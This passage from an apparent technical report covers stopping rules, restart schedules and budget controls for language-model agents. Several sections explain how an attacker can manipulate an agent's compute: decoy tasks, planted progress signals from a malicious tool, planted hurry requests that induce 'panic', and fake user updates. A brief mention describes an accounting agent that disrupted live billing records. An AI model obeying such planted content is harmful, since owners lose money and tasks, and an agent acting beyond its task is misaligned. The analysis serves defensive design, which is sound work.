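All these rules depend on an estimate, which the agent forms partly from material that an attacker may have written. Even without an attacker, the quality of unfinished work can be hard to judge. Hansen and Zilberstein point out that the length of a traveling salesman's current route is easy to measure, but the length of the shortest possible route is unknown. A 300-mile route is good if the shortest is 250 miles but poor if the shortest is 100. When a program can't observe quality directly, monitoring works only as well as the program's method of estimating quality.

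An attacker needs little influence to defeat the rule for impossible tasks. After each 1,000 tokens without success, the odds that a task is solvable fall by a factor of e<sup>−0.2</sup>, or 0.82. Suppose that during those 1,000 tokens the attacker provides a sign of progress, such as an encouraging partial result, and the agent treats it as 1.22 times as likely on a solvable task as on an impossible one. The two factors cancel, since 0.82 × 1.22 is about 1. The estimated probability that the task is solvable stays at 90%, the next 1,000 tokens always appear worth 18 cents, and the agent never stops on its own. With a hard limit of 200,000 tokens, an impossible task would cost $6 instead of 59 cents.

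The malicious tool that Zhou and colleagues built worked roughly this way, by reporting progress at each round. Kumar and colleagues suspect that self-checking prolongs work on decoys. It may have a similar effect, because each successful check is real evidence that the agent is making progress on the decoy.

A decoy can be solvable. The agent may then estimate its chance of success correctly and still waste tokens, because it overvalues an answer that is of no use to its owner. Stopping when the answer is stable would prevent overthinking on the decoy, but only after the agent had solved it. RaM's training could make the waste worse if the model learned to reason longer whenever a question looks hard, since the decoy's author can make it look as hard as they like.

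An attacker can also push the estimate toward stopping too soon. Text that makes a wrong answer look certain could trigger an early exit, with the same result as a "think less" attack. If the agent gives up when its reasoning contains too many uncertain words, an attacker could make it abandon a legitimate question by adding text that leads the model to express doubt.

### Checking progress from outside the agent

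The alternative is to measure progress with something the attacker can't write, such as the number of the owner's tests that pass, or whether a database accepts a corrected record. An encouraging message then has no effect on the stopping rule. In the example where the agent checks every 3,000 tokens, an outside check would end an impossible task after 18,000 tokens and at most 64 cents, including five checks, however promising the work looked to the agent.

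The agent's own estimate is available on any task and can reflect useful work before there is a visible result, but an attacker can make it too high or too low. An outside check is harder to manipulate but may miss real progress. For example, an agent rewriting a large program may fail every test until the last piece is in place, so a rule that requires a newly passing test every few thousand tokens would stop it too early. Hansen and Zilberstein describe a similar problem in an algorithm whose expected improvement is flat at first and substantial later.

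A decoy can waste as many tokens as a rule allows for slow but legitimate work. Kumar and colleagues' most effective decoy for a coding agent used only about 9,000 reasoning tokens, so a rule that waited 18,000 tokens for a sign of progress would not have interrupted it. Outside checks limit how much a decoy can waste, but they don't detect every decoy.

The check must also measure the right thing. In the OverServe attack, the tool's reports came from outside the agent and were true, but the attacker controlled what they measured. A better check would have tested whether the agent had finished the work its owner wanted. Many tasks, such as writing a report or researching a question, are hard to check this way without using a lot of compute.

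Where a check does exist, an owner can let the agent's own estimate end the work early but require progress confirmed by the check to extend it beyond a fixed allowance. An attacker who makes the task look promising to the agent can then use up at most the rest of that allowance. An attacker who makes it look hopeless can still cause the agent to abandon it, so this arrangement suits tasks that the agent can hand to a person, as the accounting agent should have done with its corrupted record.

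## Scheduling work when the stopping time is unknown

Sometimes an agent has to stop and hand over whatever it has finished because a user loses patience, a provider's usage limit takes effect or an attacker drains the budget. The agent's owner can't always prevent this, but can schedule the work so that a stop at almost any moment leaves a usable result.

### Repeated runs of increasing length

A contract algorithm may have nothing to return until its allotted time is up. Still, Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002) point out in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* that contract algorithms are often more intuitive to design and easier to maintain than interruptible ones. In 1991, Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein showed how to make a contract algorithm interruptible by running it repeatedly, allowing more time on each run, and keeping the answer from the longest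 run that has finished.

The schedule makes each run twice as long as the last. Runs of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens finish after a total of 1,000, 3,000, 7,000 and 15,000 tokens. If the agent is stopped just before 15,000, its longest finished run is 4,000 tokens, because the 8,000-token run hasn't returned anything yet. If it had known the stopping time, it could have used nearly 15,000 tokens on one run, almost 3.75 times as long.

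The acceleration ratio of a schedule X is the upper limit of this factor over all stopping times T:

acc(X) = the maximum over T of T / ℓ(X, T)

Here ℓ(X, T) is the length of the longest run finished by time T. A machine using the schedule would have to be acc(X) times as fast to guarantee results as good as an agent that knew the stopping time. The definition ignores stops before the first run ends, when there is no answer yet.

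The worst moment to stop is just before a run ends, when the agent has spent the time but has no answer to show for it. Suppose the longest finished run has length 2<sup>k</sup> and the next is about to end. The time used is then 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2<sup>k+1</sup>, which adds up to 2<sup>k+2</sup> − 1, so the ratio is:

(2<sup>k+2</sup> − 1) / 2<sup>k</sup> = 4 − 1/2<sup>k</sup>

The longest finished run always accounts for more than a quarter of the time used, though its lowest share gets closer to a quarter as the runs get longer. Just after a run ends, the share is slightly more than half.

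If each run is *a* times as long as the one before, the acceleration ratio is *a*²/(*a* − 1). This is 4.5 for both *a* = 1.5 and *a* = 3. Slower growth wastes more time on short runs that later ones replace, while faster growth means a longer run may be unfinished when the work is stopped.

The guarantee applies to the length of the run, and the effect on quality depends on the task. If answers improve slowly after the first few thousand tokens, losing three quarters of the time may hardly matter. If the task needs a run of at least 5,000 tokens, the schedule above produces no useful answer until it has used 15,000.

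### Why no schedule on one processor does better

Zilberstein, François Charpillet and Philippe Chassaing proved in 1999 that 4 is the lowest possible ratio on a single processor. A later proof by Bernstein and colleagues covers any number of processors and is quite short when there is only one.

Let H<sub>k</sub> be the total time that the first k runs take. Each run should be longer than the last, since a shorter one adds nothing, so the longest finished run after k runs has length H<sub>k</sub> − H<sub>k−1</sub>. If the schedule has acceleration ratio r, a stop just before the next run ends gives:

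H<sub>k+1</sub> ≤ r(H<sub>k</sub> − H<sub>k−1</sub>)

Let P<sub>k</sub> = H<sub>k+1</sub>/H<sub>k</sub>, the factor by which the total time grows with one more run. Dividing both sides by H<sub>k</sub> gives:

P<sub>k</sub> ≤ r(1 − 1/P<sub>k−1</sub>)

Suppose a schedule has a ratio r below 4. Then P² − rP + r is positive for every positive P, so r(1 − 1/P) is always smaller than P, and the growth factor must shrink with every run. Because it can't fall below 1, it would approach a limit P satisfying P ≤ r(1 − 1/P). No positive P satisfies this, so no schedule can have a ratio below 4. At a ratio of exactly 4, the only growth factor that can stay constant is 2, which gives the doubling schedule.

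### Several processors or several problems

With m processors working in parallel, the best possible ratio is (m + 1)<sup>(m+1)/m</sup>/m. Two processors reduce it from 4 to 2.6, and four reduce it to 1.9. This ratio measures elapsed time, so parallel runs help an owner whose deadline is uncertain. They don't help an owner whose money may run out, because someone paying by the token pays for every processor. For each token in the longest finished run, the owner pays for up to 4 tokens with one processor, 5.2 with two and 7.5 with four.

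An agent may also have several problems to work on without knowing when someone will stop it or which answer they will want. With n problems and one processor, the best schedule takes the problems in turn and makes each run (n + 1)/n times as long as the last. With two problems, A and B, the runs are 1 for A, 1.5 for B, 2.25 for A, 3.4 for B and so on. The acceleration ratio is:

n(1 + 1/n)<sup>n+1</sup>

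This gives 6.75 for two problems and about 28.5 for ten. *Optimal Scheduling of Contract Algorithms for Anytime Problem-Solving* (López-Ortiz, Angelopoulos and Hamel, 2014) proves that no other schedule does better, even one that doesn't take the problems in turn. The result also covers any number of processors.

A ratio of 28.5 sounds poor because it compares the schedule with an agent that knew which question was coming and ignored the other nine. If the owner needs all ten answers, even an agent that knew the stopping time would have to divide its time among them. Angelopoulos and López-Ortiz (2018), in *Interruptible Algorithms for Multiproblem Solving*, consider it fairer to compare the schedule with such an agent. If that agent divides its time equally, the ratio is 3.4 for two problems and 2.9 for ten. They also propose a stricter measure, the deficiency, in which the comparison agent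 must do at least as well as the schedule across the whole set of problems. They give a schedule whose deficiency is at most 4 for any number of problems.

### Using a prediction of the stopping time

An owner often has some idea of when a stop will come. In *Contract Scheduling With Predictions*, Angelopoulos and Kamali (2020) give the example of a medical system that doctors will probably consult just before a scheduled operation. They measure a schedule by its ratio when the prediction is correct and by its worst ratio when an adversary chooses the prediction.

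The first run in a doubling schedule can have any length, so the owner can choose it to fit a predicted stopping time without making the worst case worse. If the owner expects a stop at 12,000 tokens, the last of four runs of 800, 1,600, 3,200 and 6,400 tokens finishes exactly then. The table compares this schedule with one that starts at 1,000 tokens and one that starts at 720 so that the fourth run finishes at 10,800.

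| Actual stop (tokens) | Longest finished run, starting at 1,000 | Starting at 800 | Starting at 720 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 3,200 | 2,880 |
| 11,500 | 4,000 | 3,200 | 5,760 |
| 12,000 | 4,000 | 6,400 | 5,760 |
| 15,000 | 8,000 | 6,400 | 5,760 |
| 24,000 | 8,000 | 6,400 | 11,520 |

A correct prediction reduces the ratio to about 2, but a stop slightly earlier than predicted loses the whole benefit. Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues (2024) proved in *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* that any schedule with a ratio of 2 for a correct prediction and 4 in the worst case can return to about 4 after an arbitrarily small error.

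The third schedule in the table avoids this by finishing early. If the owner aims to finish a fraction p before the predicted time, the guaranteed ratio for a correct prediction rises from 2 to 2/(1 − p). With a 10% margin, the ratio is 2.22, and it stays at or below 2.44 if the stop comes up to 10% early or late. Angelopoulos and Kamali show that, when the owner knows the error won't exceed 10%, no schedule with a worst case of 4 can guarantee a lower ratio.

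An owner who trusts the prediction more can make the runs grow faster. Suppose each run is b times as long as the one before, and one of them ends at the predicted time. The ratio is then b/(b − 1) if the prediction is correct and b²/(b − 1) in the worst case.

| Growth factor | Finished run as a share of time used, correct prediction | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 67% | 22% |
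| 5 | 80% | 16% |

Angelopoulos and Kamali prove that this is the best possible trade-off. Tripling the runs instead of doubling them gains about 17 percentage points when the prediction is right and loses about three in the worst case. If the owner cares only about the length of the finished run, tripling is better on average when the prediction is right more than one time in seven, even if every wrong prediction leads to the worst case.

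The worst-case column also shows how much an attacker can gain by planting a false prediction, such as a message that the session will end after 12,000 tokens. With doubling, the attacker can't push the finished run below the quarter the owner would have had without any prediction, but with tripling the attacker can reduce it to 22%. A false sign of progress can do much more harm to a rule based on estimated value.

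Angelopoulos and Kamali also consider predictions in the form of yes-or-no answers about whether the stop will fall within certain periods. If the worst-case ratio is 4, three correct answers can reduce the ratio to 2.18, but one wrong answer can return it to 4. A more cautious method uses ten questions and guarantees a ratio of 2.46 even if one answer is wrong.

If the owner instead has a list of possible stopping times, the guaranteed ratio is 2.83 for two times and 3.73 for ten, so a long list is hardly better than none. Records of past stops may be more useful because they show how likely each time is. For any such distribution, Angelopoulos and colleagues can find a doubling schedule in which the average stopping time is at most about 2.77 times the average length of the finished run. They also prove that, for the hardest distribution to schedule for, small errors do little harm.

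Infinitely many schedules have a worst case of 4, so an owner needs another way to choose among them. Angelopoulos, Dürr and Melidi (2025), in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, suggest choosing by attitude to risk. A cautious owner would pick the schedule with the best average over, for example, the worst tenth of outcomes.

### Restarting a run that may never finish

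When there is no deadline, the problem is that a run may never end. Suppose half of an agent's runs succeed after 2,000 tokens and the other half loop forever. If the agent keeps going, its expected token use is infinite. If the harness restarts it after every 2,000 tokens, it needs two runs on average, or 4,000 tokens. The probability that ten runs in a row fail is less than one in a thousand.

Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman analysed this strategy in *Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms* (1993). A Las Vegas algorithm always gives a correct answer when it finishes, but its running time is random. They proved that an owner who knows the probabilities of the different running times should use the same cutoff for every run. The expected cost of a cutoff t is:

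(average tokens per run, with a stop at t) / (probability that a run succeeds by t)

In the example, a cutoff of 10,000 tokens raises the expected number of tokens used from 4,000 to 12,000, because each failed run wastes five times as many tokens. With a cutoff of 1,900, no run would succeed.

When the owner doesn't know the right cutoff, doubling it after each failure can make the expected token use infinite. In the same example, runs of 2, 4, 8 and 16 thousand tokens, and so on, each fail half the time. Each run uses twice as many tokens as the one before, but the probability of reaching it and failing is half as large. Every possible failure therefore adds 1,000 tokens to the expected total, which has no limit. Most tasks would still finish quickly, but a few would use an extremely large number of tokens.

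Luby and colleagues instead repeat short runs many times and add longer ones gradually:

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

The first 15 runs spend eight units of time on each of the four lengths. With a unit of 1,000 tokens, this sequence uses about 7,700 tokens on average to solve the example, compared with 4,000 for an owner who knew the right cutoff. If the best cutoff takes L units on average, the sequence takes at most a constant times L log L. The logarithm appears because the sequence divides its time equally among a growing number of lengths. No strategy can improve on this by more than a constant factor without knowing the probabilities.

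### Sharing time among different methods

Restarting repeats one method, but an agent may have several and not know which will work or whether some will run forever. Leonid Levin's 1973 solution, now called Levin search, runs all the candidate programs side by side and gives each a fixed share of the time. It needs a way to check answers and stops when one passes.

Suppose a coding agent gives half its tokens to its first-choice method, a quarter to a second and an eighth to a third. If only the third method works and it needs 3,000 tokens, the agent succeeds by the time it has used 24,000 tokens, even if the other two would never stop. If the harness can't pause and resume a method, it can work in rounds, doubling the total token budget each round and restarting every method with its usual share. This raises the maximum token use by a factor of up to four.

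In its full form, Levin search covers every possible program. A program of ℓ bits gets a share of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, and a suitable way of encoding programs keeps the shares from adding up to more than 1. If program A solves problem x in time T<sub>A</sub>(x), the search takes at most:

2<sup>ℓ(A)</sup> × T<sub>A</sub>(x)

The multiplier depends on the length of the program, not on the problem, but it is about a million even for a 20-bit program.

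In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) extend this result to language-model agents when a program can check the answer, such as code with tests or a proof with a proof checker. They treat a chain of thought as a random path through possible states and argue that training is valuable because it makes useful paths quicker to find. The greatest possible speed-up is 2 to the power of the number of bits that the training data shares with the solution, so ten shared bits could make the search about a thousand times faster. If time carried no penalty, a model could find the answer by brute force without learning anything, so they recommend judging agents by their success per unit of time or compute.

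A harness can give each method a fixed share of compute without searching every program. If a decoy traps one method in endless work, the agent loses only that method's share, as long as the other methods don't read the same material.

### Assumptions that language-model agents may break

The acceleration ratio relies on longer runs being at least as good as shorter ones. This isn't always true, since models in Gema and colleagues' tests became less accurate as they reasoned for longer. The owner can partly solve the problem by scoring each finished answer with an outside check and keeping the highest-scoring one instead of the one from the longest run. Without such a check, the answer from an 8,000-token run may replace a better one from a 2,000-token run. The schedule also requires each run to finish within its allotted length, which a language model may not do.

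The ratio can also be too pessimistic. Bernstein and colleagues note that some algorithms can reuse information from one run to speed up the next. An agent could start a longer run with the answer from a shorter one, but it might also carry over mistakes or an attacker's text.

The main assumption behind restarts is that each run is independent. At temperature zero, a restart with the same prompt may repeat the same loop. Even at higher temperatures, attempts may all share a misunderstanding or lack the same necessary fact.

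An owner can't detect this problem from an average success rate. If half of all runs succeed, every task may have a 50% chance on each run, in which case ten runs per task solve 99.9% of tasks. Or half the tasks may succeed every time and the other half never, in which case ten runs per task solve only 50% and use 20,000 tokens on each unsolved task. The owner can tell these cases apart by running the same test tasks several times.

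Runs are also not independent if an earlier one has changed something outside the agent. Restarting the accounting agent that disrupted live billing records would not have given it a clean start unless someone had also restored the database. Where a clean restart is possible, it also reduces the number of tokens that agents with long histories have to read. Two separate runs of 50 turns read only about half as many tokens as a single run of 100.

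The final assumption is that an adversary can't make every run fail. Contract scheduling allows an adversary to choose the worst moment to stop, but not to corrupt the work. If every run reads the same poisoned page, a decoy that takes 7,000 tokens will defeat every run with a cutoff of 2,000, and each restart wastes another 2,000 tokens. Longer runs could outlast a decoy of fixed length, but not a tool that always requires one more step. Changing the source, the tool or the method between runs may help if the attacker controls only one of them, but the number of restarts still needs its own hard limit.

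## Getting a language model to keep to a budget

Schedules of repeated runs work only if each run ends within its allotted length, and a language model may exceed that length. A developer can ask the model to keep to a certain length, cut off its reasoning, or train it either to respect a limit or to answer well whenever it is stopped. Only cutting off the reasoning is certain to take effect, and even then the model may continue reasoning in its answer.

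### Asking for a length

The easiest method is to write the budget into the prompt, for example by telling the model to think for at most 2,000 tokens, but nothing enforces such an instruction. Anthropic warns that the effect of prompts about thinking can depend on their exact wording. It advises developers to run a sample of real requests with and without the instruction and compare token use, delay and answer quality.

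A model that has been told its budget may still use it badly. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave models several questions and one shared token budget. The models mostly worked through the questions in order instead of rationing their tokens.

### Forcing the reasoning to end

A reasoning model produces a special marker when it moves from its reasoning to its answer. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this marker to control how long a model thinks, a method it calls budget forcing. If the model reaches the limit while still reasoning, the software adds the marker and the model has to begin its answer. If the model produces the marker too early, the software removes it and adds the word "Wait", which encourages the model to continue. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes the same procedure.

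Muennighoff and colleagues tested this on s1-32B, which they made by training an existing model on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. Extending its reasoning raised its score on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, or about two more problems out of 30.

Later work gives little reason to rely on the extension. In *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025), adding "Wait" sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. On most problems it barely changed the answer, and the models often repeated what they had already written. The paper attributes most of the apparent benefit of longer thinking to the method's token limit. A low limit cuts useful reasoning short, so accuracy rises as the limit is relaxed. Budget forcing is therefore better for saving tokens than for using spare ones.

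### Training a model to keep to a length

*L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) used reinforcement learning to reward a model both for correct answers and for keeping to a length stated in the prompt. The resulting model controlled the length of its reasoning better than s1 did. A 1.5-billion-parameter version also outperformed GPT-4o at the same reasoning length, which suggests that it had learned to reason more compactly and not just to stop sooner.

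The Korean company Naver used the same rewards to train its own model. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), each training prompt included the instruction "Think for maximum N tokens", with N set to one of five values between 1,024 and 16,384. For about 300 steps, the reward favoured matching the stated length, and for about 100 more it favoured using fewer tokens where possible. The original L1 model was trained on lengths from 100 to 4,000 tokens, so neither model was trained on the much longer budgets that agents often need.

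This training makes a model more likely to respect a limit but can't guarantee that it will, so the owner still needs a hard limit.

### Training for every stopping point

A model trained on length targets resembles a contract algorithm, because it must be given its budget before it starts. In *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to behave like an anytime algorithm.

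During training, the model reasoned for up to 8,000 tokens. The software then cut the same reasoning at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. At each cut, it made the model write several short answers, each of at most 128 tokens, and checked them. If P<sub>j</sub> is the probability of a stop at cut j and r<sub>j</sub> is the share of answers there that are correct, the total reward is:

R = P<sub>1</sub>r<sub>1</sub> + P<sub>2</sub>r<sub>2</sub> + P<sub>3</sub>r<sub>3</sub> + P<sub>4</sub>r<sub>4</sub>

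This strongly rewards finding the answer early. The table compares this method with ordinary training, which rewards only the final answer, and with a length penalty that Qi and colleagues adapted from L1. The penalty lowers the reward for a correct answer by up to 0.2, in proportion to the length of the reasoning. The example assumes all four cuts are equally likely and the model stops as soon as it has the answer.

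| Model finds the answer after | Ordinary reward | With length penalty | Reward across all cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 tokens | 1 | 0.925 | 0.75 |
| 7,000 tokens | 1 | 0.825 | 0.25 |

If the model finds the answer at 3,000 tokens and keeps reasoning to 8,000 without changing it, the length penalty lowers its reward, but the reward across all cuts stays the same. Training with the reward across all cuts makes early stops less harmful but doesn't directly teach the model to stop, so the owner still needs a stopping rule.

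On five sets of mathematics problems, the trained model was more accurate at every budget than one trained with GRPO, a standard method that compares several attempts at the same question. Part of the gain came from other changes, since even a version rewarded only at 8,000 tokens beat GRPO. Qi and colleagues trained the reasoning and the final answer separately, and judged each stretch of reasoning partly against the model's scores when its reasoning was cut off earlier.

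A provider could use such a model to shorten requests in progress when its service is busy. An owner could extend a run without restarting it, whereas a doubling schedule discards its earlier runs. But the main experiments used one small model on mathematics problems, with budgets of at most 8,000 tokens, so they are weak evidence about agents that work for hours.

### What the providers' settings guarantee

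OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let developers influence how much a model thinks, but most of their settings are guidance:

| Company | Guidance | Hard limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Effort level | Total output per response |
| Anthropic | Effort level; task budget for a whole job | Total output per request |
| Google | Thinking level (Gemini 3); thinking budget in tokens (Gemini 2.5) | Total output per response |

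OpenAI's effort setting "guides the model on how much to think". In *Effort*, Anthropic calls its version "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* describes thinking levels as "relative allowances".

Even a budget set in tokens may not be a strict limit. Google Cloud describes the thinking budget for Gemini 2.5 as an upper limit, but Google warns in its Gemini API guide that the model may exceed it. Google now recommends thinking levels instead of token counts. Anthropic has made a similar change, and AWS, Amazon's cloud service, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 rejects requests that set a thinking budget in tokens. Developers can't turn reasoning off completely on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

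A model can still produce a very long response at a low thinking setting. In *thinkingLevel*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one developer listed nine similar requests to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at the "low" level. Seven used between 53 and 3,188 thinking tokens. The other two used about 62,900 each, which together made up 93% of the total. We can't tell from one developer's log how often this happens, but the example illustrates why setting a low level can't replace a cap.

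The hard limits apply to reasoning and answer together. Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, points out that a lower thinking level leaves more of the total for the answer. In another forum thread, *Thinking ate all the tokens and hit MAX_TOKENS*, a developer reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had used 65,535 tokens on reasoning and returned no answer. To avoid this, OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when developers first try its models. If responses are cut off, Anthropic recommends raising the cap if the reasoning was needed and lowering the effort level otherwise.

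On newer Anthropic models, including Opus 5.5, developers can also set the effort level for an individual message during a job without invalidating the cache.

### Budgets for a whole job

An effort level and an output cap apply to individual requests. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a setting that covers the whole job, available in a test version as of June 2026. The model receives a running count of its remaining tokens, which it can use to prioritize work and finish with a summary instead of stopping halfway. The budget is "a soft hint, not a hard cap", and the model may exceed it to complete an action that would be disruptive to interrupt.

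The count includes reasoning, tool calls, tool results and answers only once each, so it leaves out the re-reading that makes up much of an agent's cost. In the earlier example of a job that adds 1,000 tokens on each of 50 turns, the budget would fall by about 50,000 tokens while the model read 1.275 million. An owner who needs to limit spending must track the re-reading separately.

A budget that is too low can also keep the model from finishing its task. Anthropic warns that a model given 20,000 tokens, the minimum allowed, for a coding job of several hours may refuse it, do only a small part or stop early. It recommends measuring how many tokens typical tasks use without a budget, then starting with a budget at the 99th percentile. Because tool results count towards the budget, a malicious tool could probably make the model finish early by returning a very long result.

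### Stopping a model in the middle of its reasoning

The value of a forced stop depends on what the model does next. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* They let models finish their reasoning, then cut it at points from 10% to 90% of its full length. At each point, they forced the model to answer, asked it to hurry or gave it new information.

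The main tests used three open-weight models: Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2. The tasks were school word problems, competition mathematics (including AIME) and programming problems from LiveCodeBench.

After a forced stop, accuracy mostly rose with the amount of reasoning the model had completed, as it would for an anytime algorithm. There were a few exceptions, such as Magistral, which sometimes did slightly better on programming problems when stopped late than when allowed to finish.

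But on the harder problems, models whose reasoning was cut short often continued it in their answers, which were sometimes ten times as long as usual. Wu and colleagues call this "reasoning leakage". In one programming task, the model filled its code with comments in which it proposed a rule, found that the rule failed on an example, and tried another.

Leakage can cancel much of the saving. Suppose a model normally uses 10,000 tokens to reason and 500 to answer. If the answer stays the same length, stopping the reasoning at 3,000 tokens reduces the total from 10,500 to 3,500, a saving of two thirds. If the answer becomes ten times as long, the total is 8,000 and the saving is only 24%. Graphs that plot accuracy against reasoning tokens alone can therefore overstate the saving from early stopping.

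Wu and colleagues also tried a stricter stop, in which the software began the answer in the required format so that the model had to complete it at once. On mathematics problems, this usually shortened the answers but made them less accurate, which suggests that the leaked reasoning had been useful. The stricter stop made little difference to code, where the model could still reason in comments.

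Small models leaked more, even under the stricter stop. On one word problem, Qwen3-1.7B answered 12, then explained its working and arrived at 24, so a program that read only the first answer would have recorded 12.

### Asking a model to hurry

A request to hurry leaves the amount of further reasoning up to the model. Qwen3 and GPT-OSS generally finished sooner after such a request, while Magistral changed little. When the request came 90% of the way through the original reasoning, some models used more tokens than they would have without it, because they generated extra reasoning about the request itself.

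Accuracy held up on the easier tasks but fell by up to 30% on AIME and LiveCodeBench, where models sometimes abandoned their reasoning almost at once and gave a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues call this "panic". In their overview of results at the 30% point, they attribute over 90% of the new errors to panic, though elsewhere they attribute up to 80% of the lost performance to it.

They counted a model as panicking if it ended its reasoning after using less than 1% of the space it had left. This measure agreed with human judgement in 90% of a sample of 50 cases. GPT-OSS-20B panicked most often when the request came early:

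| Reasoning completed before the request | Panic rate on AIME | Panic rate on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.2% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 18.8% | 7.1% |
| 70% | 11.1% | 6.0% |
| 90% | 4.6% | 4.9% |

One example concerned a lottery with 210 possible draws, of which 115 win a prize and one wins the grand prize. The task was to find the probability that a player who had won something had won the grand prize. The model had already worked out the 115 when the request arrived, but it answered 1/105 instead of 1/115.

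GPT-OSS-120B panicked more often than the 20-billion-parameter version, at a rate of 52.8% compared with 30.7%. A prompt asking for very short reasoning steps did not help either. With that prompt, Qwen3-8B panicked on 13.1% of AIME attempts when hurried at the 30% point, compared with 3.8% without it. Its answers after a forced stop were still 1.4 times as long as normal on AIME and 6.3 times as long on LiveCodeBench.

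### Changing the task partway through

For the third kind of interruption, Wu and colleagues gave each model an altered problem and then corrected it partway through the reasoning. For example, they might change a grid from 18 by 18 squares to 8 by 8. The model could answer correctly only if it used the correction.

Accuracy fell by up to 60%, and it fell most when the correction came late. At the 30% point, roughly 80% of the errors involved what Wu and colleagues call "self-doubt", in which the model treated the correction as possibly fake and continued with the original problem, despite instructions to expect updates.

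Adding a short statement in the model's own voice, saying it had verified that the update came from the user, solved the problem on the easier mathematics sets. It helped less on AIME, and Qwen3 remained unreliable on code. With the added statement, updating the task usually used fewer tokens in total than starting again. For GPT-OSS on programming problems, updating never used more than 110% of the tokens needed without an interruption.

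Some doubt is useful in an agent that reads material from strangers, since a planted instruction can look like a change of plan from the user. An owner who tells the agent that the user has verified an update should make sure attackers can't send updates through the same channel.

### How far the results apply

These tests cover single questions with one interruption each and no tools. An agent's harness can also add a message between two calls, when the model isn't mid-reasoning, and the results may not apply then. Wu and colleagues expect similar problems in longer tasks, which they haven't tested.

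They also couldn't run the same tests on commercial models, whose providers don't let outsiders edit the reasoning in progress. Instead, they turned off GPT-5.4-Mini's internal reasoning and had it write its thoughts in its visible output. All three problems appeared, but the model performed far below its normal level in this setup. OpenAI says its newer GPT-6 Astra takes in new requirements and changes course when asked, but a developer who depends on this would need to test it.

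### Limiting reasoning and answer together

If an owner limits only the reasoning, the model may move it into the answer. A hard limit on the total is safer, as long as it leaves enough room for the answer. The output cap on a commercial service already limits the total.

Someone running an open model can also cap the reasoning and the answer separately. For example, the software can end the reasoning at 3,000 tokens and allow another 1,000 for the answer, including any working the model still needs to show. The total is then at most 4,000 tokens, even if the model keeps reasoning in its answer. An agent also needs a limit on its number of calls.

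A request to hurry can't replace that limit, and it may lower accuracy on the hard tasks that run long. Before relying on such a request, an owner should try it on difficult tasks at several points in the reasoning and compare the results with a forced stop and with letting the model finish. A hundred tasks are enough to measure a panic rate of about 30% to within nine percentage points. The tests should include a request planted in a web page or tool result, because an attacker could use one to make the model panic and think too little.

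## Dividing one budget among several tasks

An agent often has a queue of tasks, such as support tickets or open bugs, and a single budget for all of them. The stopping rule for a single task still applies, but the case against continuing now includes whatever the same tokens could have achieved on the other tasks.

### The knapsack problem

Choosing which tasks to run within a compute budget B is a knapsack problem, named after a hiker choosing what to pack in a bag of limited size. Each task i needs c<sub>i</sub> units of compute, succeeds with probability p<sub>i</sub>, and has value v<sub>i</sub> if it succeeds. The agent should choose the set of tasks with the highest total p<sub>i</sub>v<sub>i</sub> that needs no more than B units of compute altogether.

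Suppose the budget is 10,000 tokens and three tasks are certain to succeed if fully funded:

| Task | Cost (tokens) | Points | Points per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8,000 | 5 | 0.63 |
| Second | 4,000 | 4 | 1 |
| Third | 5,000 | 5 | 1 |

An agent that works in order finishes the first task, earns 5 points, and has 2,000 tokens left, which isn't enough for either of the others. If it skips the first task, it can finish the other two for 9,000 tokens and earn 9 points.

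Choosing tasks by points per token gives the best result here, but it can fail when one task is large. If a 1,000-token task is worth 2 points and a 10,000-token task is worth 10, the agent takes the small one and has too few tokens left for the large one.

A real agent doesn't know in advance how many tokens each task will take. Dean, Goemans and Vondrák (2008), in *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem*, studied a version with known values and random sizes, in which changing the plan as sizes become known can increase the total value. Suppose an agent has 10,000 tokens. Task X is worth 4 points and takes either 2,000 or 6,000 tokens, with equal probability. Task Y is worth 5 points and takes 8,000 tokens, and task Z is worth 3 points and takes 4,000. An agent that starts with X can then do Y if X took 2,000 tokens, or Z if X took 6,000, for an average of 8 points. No order fixed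 in advance averages more than 7.

The best adaptive plan earns at most four times as much as the best fixed one, and Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Stochastic Knapsack*, show that it can earn at least 1.37 times as much. If going over budget forfeits everything, as when a model reaches its output cap before writing down any of its answers, the best adaptive plan can earn at least twice as much, and checking the remaining budget just once can raise the expected total by up to 69%. *Stochastic Combinatorial Optimization via Poisson Approximation* (2012) extends the problem by allowing an agent to abandon a task partway through.

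### Exams with a shared budget

In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, published in August 2026, Fan and colleagues tested whether models make such choices. They gave seven models mathematics exams of 5, 10 and 20 questions. Each model saw all the questions and their point values at once and could answer in any order. The table shows how the number of tokens a question received correlated with its position, difficulty and point value. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and a negative correlation with position means that later questions received fewer tokens.

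| Questions | Position | Difficulty | Point value | Questions seriously attempted (open models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.17 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 80% |
| 10 | −0.38 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 61% |
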